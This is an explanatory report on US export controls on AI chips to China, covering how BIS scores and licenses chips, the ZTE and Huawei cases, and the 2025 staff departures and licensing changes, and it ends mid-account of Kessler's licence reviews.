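# US chip export controls, 2025 to 2026: staff losses, policy reversals and the party split over Nvidia and China

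## How chip export controls work and who runs them

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get the government's permission before selling their most powerful processors to buyers in certain countries, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency inside the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides who gets permission and investigates violations. BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, and for several years both parties in Congress backed them. Since January 2025, many of the agency's senior staff have left, and President Donald Trump's administration has dropped or suspended several rules. Agreement between the parties has also weakened, largely over sales by Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

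People disagree over whether this amounts to dismantling the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee that the agency was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He also said that before Trump's return, penalties were "anemic" and officials rubber-stamped licences. Judging either view requires knowing what the agency does and what state it was in before 2025.

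### Why the controls fall on chips

Training an AI model takes an immense amount of simple arithmetic, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips. A government can block chips more easily than research papers or software, which cross borders in seconds, because chips must be manufactured, sold and shipped. The number of chips matters as well as their quality. BIS said its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which set chip limits for most of the world, targeted "large clusters" of advanced chips.

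Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs the H200, one of the chips at the centre of the later dispute, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes it, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. BIS controls foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that competitors have been catching up with Nvidia, but not enough to force a major shift in the market.

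The official case for the controls is military. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's version of the usual objection, that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes, and that it would keep its own as focused as it could.

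### How BIS scores a chip

BIS draws its line with a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because the industry, by convention, counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Because the formula includes it, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

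The main threshold set in 2023 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 150 × 16) or 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers (2 × 300 × 8). If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

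A single threshold would be easy to evade by using more, smaller chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

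Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with these limits in mind. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists it at a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, 32 points under one limit and just below the other. The formula also leaves out memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's processing score, but its memory runs at 4.0 terabytes per second against the H200's 4.8, and memory speed matters a lot for running a model, as opposed to training one.

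*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), puts the H200 at nine times more processing power than the controls permit, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts it at almost ten times. Both figures are consistent with a comparison to the 1,600 floor, but against the 4,800 threshold the ratio is 3.3.

### One shipment through the system

A seller with an order for H200s from a company in China first has to classify the chip by finding its code on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods that may need a licence. Sellers who are unsure can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under *Part 750*, its regulation on licence applications. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090. The code and the destination determine whether the seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship that item to that buyer or country.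 The 2023 rule required a licence to ship such chips to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. A January 2026 rule opened a route for some stronger chips, including the H200.

The application must include a purchase order and the chips' combined TPP, according to the August 2026 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs rules. BIS generally caps the licence at the quantity in the purchase order.

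BIS then has nine days for a first review. It can ask for missing information, approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because no licence is necessary, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. These departments may review any application they choose. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial, and must cite its legal grounds if it recommends denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection, so a department with too few reviewers can lose its chance to object.

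Disagreement sends the application up a ladder of committees, each with its own deadline:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
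| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President. The regulation sets no deadline for the President. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, can take a case to the Advisory Committee.

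Applications can also take longer than 90 days because the clock stops while BIS negotiates changes with the applicant, checks the buyer abroad or consults another government. BIS reported an average of 38 days for fiscal year 2023, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In the think tank's survey of early 2026, 56 percent of respondents put their average above 180 days. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, most of them in semiconductors, and firms with a grievance had more reason to reply. The two figures are therefore hard to compare, but they leave little doubt that applications can take far longer than 90 days.

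The review between departments already had faults before 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that the reviewing departments lacked ready access to some of BIS's information on foreign buyers. Officials in those departments sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, which got them the missing documents. Defense officials also said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged five of these cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the sale.

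### The two halves of BIS and the agencies around it

Export Administration, one half of BIS, writes the rules and decides licence applications. Its engineers and analysts also investigate whether imports threaten national security, which is the basis for tariffs on steel, cars and other goods, so they have to split their time between chip controls and trade policy. Agents in the other half, Export Enforcement, investigate violations. A third office, separate from export controls, screens foreign technology coming into the United States.

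Export Enforcement also checks foreign buyers to catch diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a forbidden buyer or country. Its officers, or officials acting for them, visit a company before BIS grants a licence to confirm that the company is what it claims to be, or after delivery to confirm that the goods are still there. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* counted more than 1,440 such checks in 60 countries in the preceding fiscal year, and only 12 export control officers stationed abroad, in ten cities. Field agents in the United States carried an average of 23 cases each (the same document gives 26 elsewhere), compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents on similar work. BIS published these figures in a request for funding, so it had good reason to stress the workload.

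When a check or an investigation turns up a risky company, BIS can propose adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive US goods without a licence. The End-User Review Committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury, makes the decision. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, any member can propose a name, and a vote follows within 30 days unless all agree to postpone it. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list, at least until someone appeals to the same higher committees that hear licence disputes.

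BIS agents can build a criminal case, but the Justice Department prosecutes it. BIS itself can impose civil fines and bar a company from exporting. The State Department reviews licences and chairs the specialist groups on missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological exports. The National Security Council (NSC), the President's staff for coordinating foreign and defence policy, has no formal role under the licensing regulation. It exerts influence through policy talks between departments, which include BIS.

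Congress funds chip export controls and provides their legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order under emergency powers. The 2018 act gave licensing and the control list permanent legal authority and gave investigators added powers, including border searches and undercover operations. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect, as the agency noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS can therefore impose a new control overnight, and an administration that dislikes it can withdraw it almost as fast.

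The administration has asked Congress to expand the agency. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for 290 more enforcement agents, who he said would pay for themselves through fines.

### The baseline before 2025

Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585, and GAO found that its budget roughly doubled. Staffing for chip controls grew less than these totals suggest, because 104 of the 182 added positions went to the office that screens incoming technology. Export Enforcement grew from 171 to 247, while Export Administration went from 217 to 218, even as yearly licence applications rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023 and additions to the Entity List rose 151 percent. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 funded positions were vacant.

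The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not worked out how many employees it needed. It last attempted a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. By the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a new plan. In December 2025, the department told GAO that it would not respond further, and all four of the audit's recommendations remained open.

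So BIS was already thinly staffed in 2024, and Kessler's criticism of it has some support. On penalties, its budget request lists only about $6.5 million in civil fines and nearly $5 million in criminal fines for the year before, although it also lists a $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate in April 2023. The evidence that BIS rubber-stamped applications is weaker, because GAO studied staffing and information-sharing, not how often BIS denied applications.

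Any loss since then has to show up somewhere in the agency's work. Enforcement capacity, as the term is used here, means the ability to do four jobs:

- Write rules, and revise them as chip designers find ways under the limits. This falls to Export Administration.
- Judge licences, which takes engineers who understand the chips and reviewers in the other departments who answer within 30 days.
- List risky buyers. Analysts in Export Enforcement find the names, and the End-User Review Committee votes on them.
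- Detect and punish violations, through agents at home, officers abroad and prosecutors at the Justice Department.

When officials withdraw a rule as a policy choice, the agency has the capacity to write it again, as long as the people who know how still work there.

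## How both parties came to back chip controls, 2018 to January 2025

The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip rules, met almost no resistance in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in April 2018. The House then combined it with a bill that tightened the government's screening of foreign investment. The Financial Services Committee had passed that bill 53 to 0.

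Members of both parties gave much the same reason in the June floor debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018). Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, warned that Chinese investment in early-stage American technology, including AI, would help modernise China's military. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, spoke of a "massive surge in malign investments" by China and others.

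The same debate included early versions of arguments that later divided people over chips. Denny Heck, a Washington Democrat, said that stopping rivals from buying a capability in the United States would not make the country safer if they then bought it from an ally. He was talking about company takeovers, but the point applies equally to exports. Barr, whose district has a Toyota plant that supports 8,500 jobs, wanted the country to stay open to harmless foreign investment. A Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, worried about the opposite problem, won an amendment requiring the Commerce Department to study how exports of manufacturing tools hurt American defence suppliers.

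Congress put the package into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Ed Royce, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in *Chairman Royce Statement on NDAA Passage* that China and Russia had exploited gaps in the lapsed Cold War controls. The law also set up a formal process for departments to identify new technologies that need controls, according to *Export Control Reform Act Paves the Way for Tighter Controls* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

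The House passed the bill 359 to 54 and the Senate 87 to 10, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The bill covered $717 billion of defence policy, so these totals are weak evidence of members' views on export controls, and the voice vote in committee is better evidence. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, was one of the ten senators who voted against the bill, because he considered it too soft on a Chinese company.

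### The ZTE case

ZTE was a Shenzhen-based maker of phones and network equipment with almost 75,000 employees. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping telecommunications equipment to Iran and North Korea and for lying to US investigators. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods, but suspended the ban on condition that ZTE commit no further violations. ZTE told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible. When BIS asked for proof, it learned that ZTE had paid them full bonuses.

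BIS activated the ban on ZTE in April 2018. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described this as a regulatory action unrelated to trade disputes. ZTE, which depended on American parts, soon halted its main operations.

Within a month, the ban had become part of President Trump's dealings with China. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, later described a phone call on 8 May in his memoir, which Zheng summarised in *John Bolton book reveals 'Xi Jinping's personal appeals to Donald Trump'*. In Bolton's account, China's president Xi Jinping raised the ban, and Trump said he had already told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to work something out. Xi replied that he would owe Trump a favour, and Trump said he was doing it because of Xi.

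Most of the corroboration for the former aide's memoir comes from Trump himself. On 13 May he tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because China had lost too many jobs. On 22 May, according to a White House transcript, he told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into it and that he was doing so "as a favor". *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, also called the deal a personal favour to Xi, meant to build goodwill before Trump's summit with North Korea.

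The administration had a case on the merits. Trump pointed out that his own administration had shut ZTE down, and that American companies that sold ZTE many of its parts were losing business. The June settlement was also severe. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to employ a compliance team that BIS chose and supervised, and BIS could activate a new suspended ban if ZTE committed further violations. The Commerce Department (2018) called these the harshest penalties and strictest compliance measures it had ever imposed in such a case.

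Many members of Congress were not persuaded. The House Appropriations Committee had already voted in May to stop Commerce from softening the penalty, FreightWaves reported. In the Senate, Republicans Rubio and Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sponsored an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment restored the seven-year ban and barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company. On 18 June the Senate passed the bill with the amendment, 85 to 10, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*.

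The House version of the defence bill did not include the ban, and in July the negotiators who merged the two bills dropped it. They kept only the limits on federal dealings with ZTE and Huawei. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) gives two explanations, both from unnamed congressional sources. The Congressional Budget Office had counted the ban as a cost because the government would lose about $1.3 billion from the settlement, and the White House had lobbied hard. One source added that the Democrats had not fought much and were glad of the budget excuse. Commerce lifted the ban that month. Defense One's *Senate passes 2019 NDAA* (2018) reported that Rubio then voted against an annual defence bill for the first time.

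Washington does not usually drop a legal penalty in return for foreign concessions, though governments often weigh diplomacy when they decide whom to punish. Adam Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, was "flabbergasted", according to Good Authority's *Bolton alleges that Trump helped out China's leader on ZTE*. The case also showed that Congress is in a weak position, because a president can lift an export penalty with an order to Commerce, while Congress has to pass a law to restore it, which the president can veto.

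### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, citing a Justice Department indictment that alleged sanctions violations and obstruction of justice. Four days later it issued a temporary licence that let some business continue. In June, according to Bolton, Xi personally appealed on Huawei's behalf too. At a summit in Japan that month, Trump said American companies could sell to Huawei where there was no threat to national security.

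This time, senators tried to act before a deal. A bill from Cotton and Van Hollen would have kept Huawei on the Entity List unless Congress passed a law to remove it, and would have let Congress overturn any waivers. Three senators from each party introduced the bill, as did two Republicans and two Democrats in the House. Republicans could support it to uphold Trump's policy, while Democrats could support it to stop him from reversing that policy. *Cotton, Van Hollen, Colleagues Introduce the Defending America's 5G Future Act* (2019), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, quotes Cotton saying the bill "reinforces the president's decision" and Van Hollen saying Trump should not be able to "trade away" security concerns.

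The administration then tightened the controls in 2020. Huawei had kept designing its own chips and having foreign factories make them with American equipment, so in May BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to require a licence for such chips. In August, after the temporary licence had expired, it extended the rule to nearly any foreign-made chip that used American technology and was bound for Huawei, and it listed 38 more affiliates in 21 countries.

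These measures applied to one company and its affiliates, which left room for evasion. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a group of buyers tied to the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, so the company could resume buying American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### From one company to a whole country

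The Biden administration kept the Huawei restrictions and added controls on China as a whole. The October 2022 rules, which BIS summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), put the most powerful AI chips on the control list. They also required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory chips. BIS said it would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories produce advanced chips.

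Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and other Republicans praised the rules, according to the magazine The Diplomat (2023). This is probably the best evidence for the consensus, since a Republican leader had little to gain by praising a Democratic administration a month before the midterm elections.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips now needed a licence, so it quickly made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed under the limits by exchanging data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS concluded that chips like these could still train models nearly as well as the best available, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In October 2023 BIS brought them under control by adopting TPP and performance density as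 its measures. By then Chinese buyers had some of the chips, and the developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Within weeks of the new rules, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, including the H20.

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of chip-making equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List (The Asia Group, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps AI chips supplied with data. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, another CSIS analysis, called the package a "bombshell" and noted that the first Trump administration had also made major changes to chip controls in its last months.

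Congress did not have to vote on these rules. BIS issued them under the 2018 law, and GAO reported that the 2022 and 2023 rules took effect before the public had finished commenting, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling. Members could therefore praise the controls without defending a vote that cost an employer in their district money.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Chinese companies could get around a ban on imports by buying through other countries or by remote access, meaning renting computing power from chips in a data centre abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 therefore sorted countries into three groups:

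| Group | Who was in it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries that work with the United States on intelligence, security and chips | No licence needed |
| Most of the world | Nearly everyone else | Approval likely for vetted data centres, with caps on total computing power |
| Countries of concern | China, Russia, North Korea and others | BIS presumed denial |

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are required to run it. This restriction applied to the most advanced American models whose developers keep the weights private.

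The middle group was the contentious part. NATO alone has 31 members besides the United States, so at least 13 allies were not on the list of close partners. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule, calling it burdensome.

Some of the disagreements from 2018 had grown by this point. The Biden administration had negotiated matching equipment controls with Japan and the Netherlands and exempted some allied countries from the December 2024 rules, but its limits on memory chips also covered South Korean companies operating in China. The Congressional Research Service described the dispute over industry's losses without settling it. Some companies and analysts argued that selling chips would keep China dependent on American suppliers. Others answered that sales would give China what it could not yet make for itself. A third argument was that the controls pushed China to build its own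 industry, although Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway.

These disagreements did not follow party lines closely. In the ZTE case, a Republican president cited the losses of American suppliers, while Republican senators dismissed them.

### The Select Committee and the complaints about BIS

In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. All 65 votes against came from Democrats. The committee could investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but could not send bills to the floor. Its chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who had sponsored the House version of the Huawei bill. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, argued that Congress had to stay united because Beijing wanted it divided. The Diplomat described the committee as unusually bipartisan for a polarized Washington.

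Members of both parties also complained about BIS. Democrats on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, spent 15 months investigating why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), their staff's report, concluded that enforcement was "a shadow of what it should be". BIS relied on computer systems from 2006 and could not afford enough checks on foreign buyers.

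Besides funding, the staff faulted BIS for letting chip companies design their own compliance programmes without requiring outside review, and for failing to impose the larger fines it had said were necessary. The staff called BIS's funding "mostly stagnant" since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the growth that GAO found.

Republicans complained more about licences. McCaul, who became chairman of House Foreign Affairs in 2023, argued that BIS approved too many sales to China, and Kessler later repeated the charge in his remark about rubber-stamping. The Congressional Research Service describes several cases that fit it. Until December 2024, BIS kept AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, on a list of buyers that needed no individual licences. It also left factories that experts link to Huawei's AI chips off the Entity List, and never listed Changxin Memory, which leads China's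 effort to make high-bandwidth memory. All this shows that neither party thought the controls were too strict in practice, though it doesn't establish how often BIS should have refused licences.

### How deep the agreement went

Roll Call (2021) reported that both parties saw China as the country's main long-term rival, but that McCaul and Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who then chaired House Foreign Affairs, could not write a China bill together. China Focus' *Speaking With One Voice?* (2021) sorted House bills on China into six groups, including security, the economy and human rights, and found the parties divided in all six. The Diplomat's *Does the 2024 US Defense Policy Bill Signify Bipartisan Agreement on China?* (2023) found less consensus than the final vote suggested, especially among rank-and-file members. Among voters, Republicans were almost twice as likely as Democrats to favour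 limiting China's power, according to The Diplomat's *The US Consensus on China Is Just a Mirage* (2021).

Some of the agreement may also have come from reluctance to dissent. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, found moderates on the defensive in Congress, where being tough on China had come to be equated with being pro-American. Moderates may also have held back because China was one of the last subjects the parties still cooperated on. According to China Focus' *Under Pressure*, the commentator Fareed Zakaria compared the Select Committee's first hearing to the 1950s and called the consensus "a classic example of groupthink".

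The National Interest's *Deconstructing the Bipartisan Consensus on the China Threat* disputed some of the evidence. Krishnamoorthi had said that China seeks to "lead the world", apparently quoting a 2017 speech by Xi, but scholars more reliably translate the phrase as becoming "a global leader".

The political scientists Myrick, Eng and Weinberg (2022), in *Countering Partisanship and Threat Inflation in U.S.-China Policy*, expected China policy to become a partisan issue eventually, as most foreign policy issues that voters notice do. Good Authority's *Democrats and Republicans seem to agree about one foreign policy point* offers an explanation, citing the political scientist Frances Lee's finding that congressional leaders are more likely to politicise an issue when a president of the other party champions it. On this account, support for a control depends partly on which party holds the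 White House.

Most of this research covers China policy in general, from Covid to Taiwan, so it is weaker evidence about chips. Republicans welcomed Biden's 2022 chip rules, which is an exception to Lee's pattern, but Biden was tightening the controls, and Republicans who wanted them tighter had no reason to object. A president who wants to loosen the controls is a harder test. Before 2025, that had happened with ZTE and, briefly, with Huawei. Both times, senators from the president's own party objected publicly, but in the ZTE case a Republican Congress still gave way.

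In December 2025, after Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, seven senators, all Democrats, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the decision departed from "longstanding bipartisan efforts" to keep such technology from China's military (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

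## Dismissals, retirements and a withdrawn nomination in 2025

Many of the people who wrote and ran the chip controls were career officials, who stay when the presidency changes hands. Within weeks of Trump's return in January 2025, several of the most senior had left BIS or were leaving. Trump also dismissed technology staff at the White House. In September he withdrew his nomination of Landon Heid to run Export Administration, the half of BIS that writes rules and handles licensing. Heid was a China hawk, meaning someone who favours strict limits on China's access to American technology, trade or investment.

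### Who left BIS, and how

Matthew Borman had held senior posts at BIS for more than 20 years. According to CSIS's profile *Matthew S. Borman*, he played a central part in drafting the 2018 export control law and in coordinating restrictions on Russia with other governments. He also worked on the chip controls under both Trump and Biden. In early February 2025 he was the acting head of Export Administration. That month, Reuters reporters Alper and Freifeld wrote that the administration had asked him to resign. A fuller version of the story, *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*, said it had forced him out. Both versions relied on three unnamed sources.

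Eileen Albanese ran the office that handles licences for semiconductors and other goods controlled for national security. All three Reuters sources said she had left, and two said the administration had forced her out as well. Her career had lasted nearly three decades, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025).

Karen NiesVogel, who directed the Office of Exporter Services, had long been planning to retire, according to two people who knew her thinking. They were cited in *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, a report in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. The bureau lost experience when she left, as it did with the other departures, but her retirement is poor evidence of a purge.

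None of the BIS departures is a confirmed dismissal. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no comment on Borman or Albanese, and in early March Export Compliance Daily reported that it was still unclear whether BIS had fired anyone. According to *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Gibson Dunn, most of the bureau's senior leaders took forced "early retirement" in the administration's first two months. That may be the most accurate description of Borman's and Albanese's departures, but it is also based on press reports.

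By late May, dozens of career officials had left BIS and other enforcement agencies, including senior engineers and division directors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). Dan Clutch, the acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, had a retirement party at the end of July and started at the equipment maker Caterpillar in August. In an April 2026 article, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Bloomberg reported that 10 of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 13 directors or more senior officials had left, nine of whom had worked at the bureau for a decade or more.

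Reuters attributed Borman's removal to a wider drive to shrink the government and push out career officials, whom the administration often accused, without evidence, of trying to subvert its agenda. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought the department was "a victim, not a target" of general chaos, but he also expected Trump to explore looser technology controls as part of a deal with Beijing.

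### Dismissals at the White House and a departure from State

In early April 2025 the right-wing activist Laura Loomer, who held no government post, met Trump at the White House and urged him to remove National Security Council (NSC) staff she considered disloyal. Press reports the next day named several officials he had dismissed, including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. Trump confirmed that he had let some staff go but denied that Loomer was behind it, and the reason for the dismissals is unclear. Alex Wong, the deputy national security adviser and an Asia specialist, whom Loomer had also attacked in public, left in May. Later that month the White House removed dozens more people as it shrank the council.

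Loomer's complaint was about loyalty to Trump, and nothing in it suggests that she was trying to loosen chip controls. Feith's dismissal could still loosen them, because his job covered technology competition with China and he was one of the people who could have argued for strict controls when departments disagreed.

Chris McGuire, an expert on technology and national security, left the State Department in the summer of 2025 and within months became a public critic of the administration's chip policy.

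### The licensing pause

Trump ordered a review of the export control system on his first day back in office, telling the Commerce and State Departments to look for "loopholes". In early February, BIS stopped processing licence applications filed after the 5th. It gave exporters no notice or guidance, and lawyers who spoke to The Korea Times guessed that Trump's order was the cause.

James Rockas, the acting under secretary for most of that month, led a review of licence applications. He had worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department during Trump's first term and then run a conservative advocacy group. People familiar with the review told Export Compliance Daily that he asked to examine many of the applications himself, though he seemed to have little expertise in export controls. A former senior official protested in a letter to every member of the Senate Banking Committee. The official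 wrote that staff were printing out applications the departments had already agreed on so that Rockas could decide them personally, "in direct violation" of the 2018 law. The official said nobody replied. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees export controls, told the newsletter that he had not known about the pause.

Late in February Robert Burkett, the bureau's chief of staff, replaced Rockas, and BIS began processing some applications. Export Compliance Daily found in the government's online tracking system that BIS had sent some February applications, previously marked as on hold, to other departments for review and had approved one licence on 25 February. Several lawyers believed BIS was still holding the more sensitive applications, such as those for advanced technology going to China.

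Accounts conflict on how long the pause lasted. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, cited an April 2025 report that the pause was back in place. Bloomberg, relying on one person and photographs of a licensing officer's operating procedures, reported that an instruction to suspend all processing was in effect in March and lasted months. The tracking records rule out a complete standstill from February onward, so a partial pause that BIS eased and then tightened again probably fits the evidence best.

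The pause does not look like an attempt to help China. Rockas and Burkett had both contributed to the Commerce chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for overhauling the federal government. The chapter accused BIS of letting sensitive goods reach American adversaries, and proposed ending licence exceptions for China and moving it into the same group as Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Thea Kendler, who ran Export Administration under Biden, called both proposals "devastating" for national security because they would cut off trade that American technological leadership depends on. Trump had disavowed the plan, and former officials doubted that he would go that far. Still, the bureau's first leaders in 2025 came from a circle that thought the controls were too weak.

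### Kessler takes over

The Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler as under secretary in March 2025 by a vote of 54 to 45, according to ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*. He had been a trade lawyer at WilmerHale and had worked in another part of the Commerce Department during Trump's first term. At his hearing he called for "muscular enforcement" and said BIS might need more people. Soon after taking office he reportedly told staff that further cuts were still possible. Rockas stayed on as his deputy until late April, when he moved to the State Department, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Project 2025 Contributor No Longer With BIS as Deputy Undersecretary* (2025).

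At an early meeting, Kessler urged his staff to limit communication with companies, and he later asked them to log all meetings in a spreadsheet, two people told Reuters in an August 2025 story that Marine Link ran as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). They also said it was hard to get his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Some contact continued, mostly about pending applications.

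In CSIS's *Management Matters*, William Reinsch, a former head of the bureau, argued that officials who can't talk to chip companies fall behind the technology they are supposed to control, because BIS engineers do not work in the industry and its products often last only a few years. Companies are also the first to see suspicious orders. If they don't know what worries the government, and the government doesn't hear who is trying to buy, both compliance and enforcement suffer. Reinsch added that the bureau had left its technical advisory committees dormant and limited staff travel to discuss controls with other countries. It had also said it would stop attending the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country group that coordinates export controls.

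The larger change was in how licences were reviewed. Kessler's predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications, but several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every one, and that he now has a computer system that lets him block any licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, which would take him more than three hours at two minutes each. When industry representatives complained about delays, he reportedly told companies to call him to get a licence approved. This probably helps companies whose executives can reach an under secretary more than it helps small exporters.

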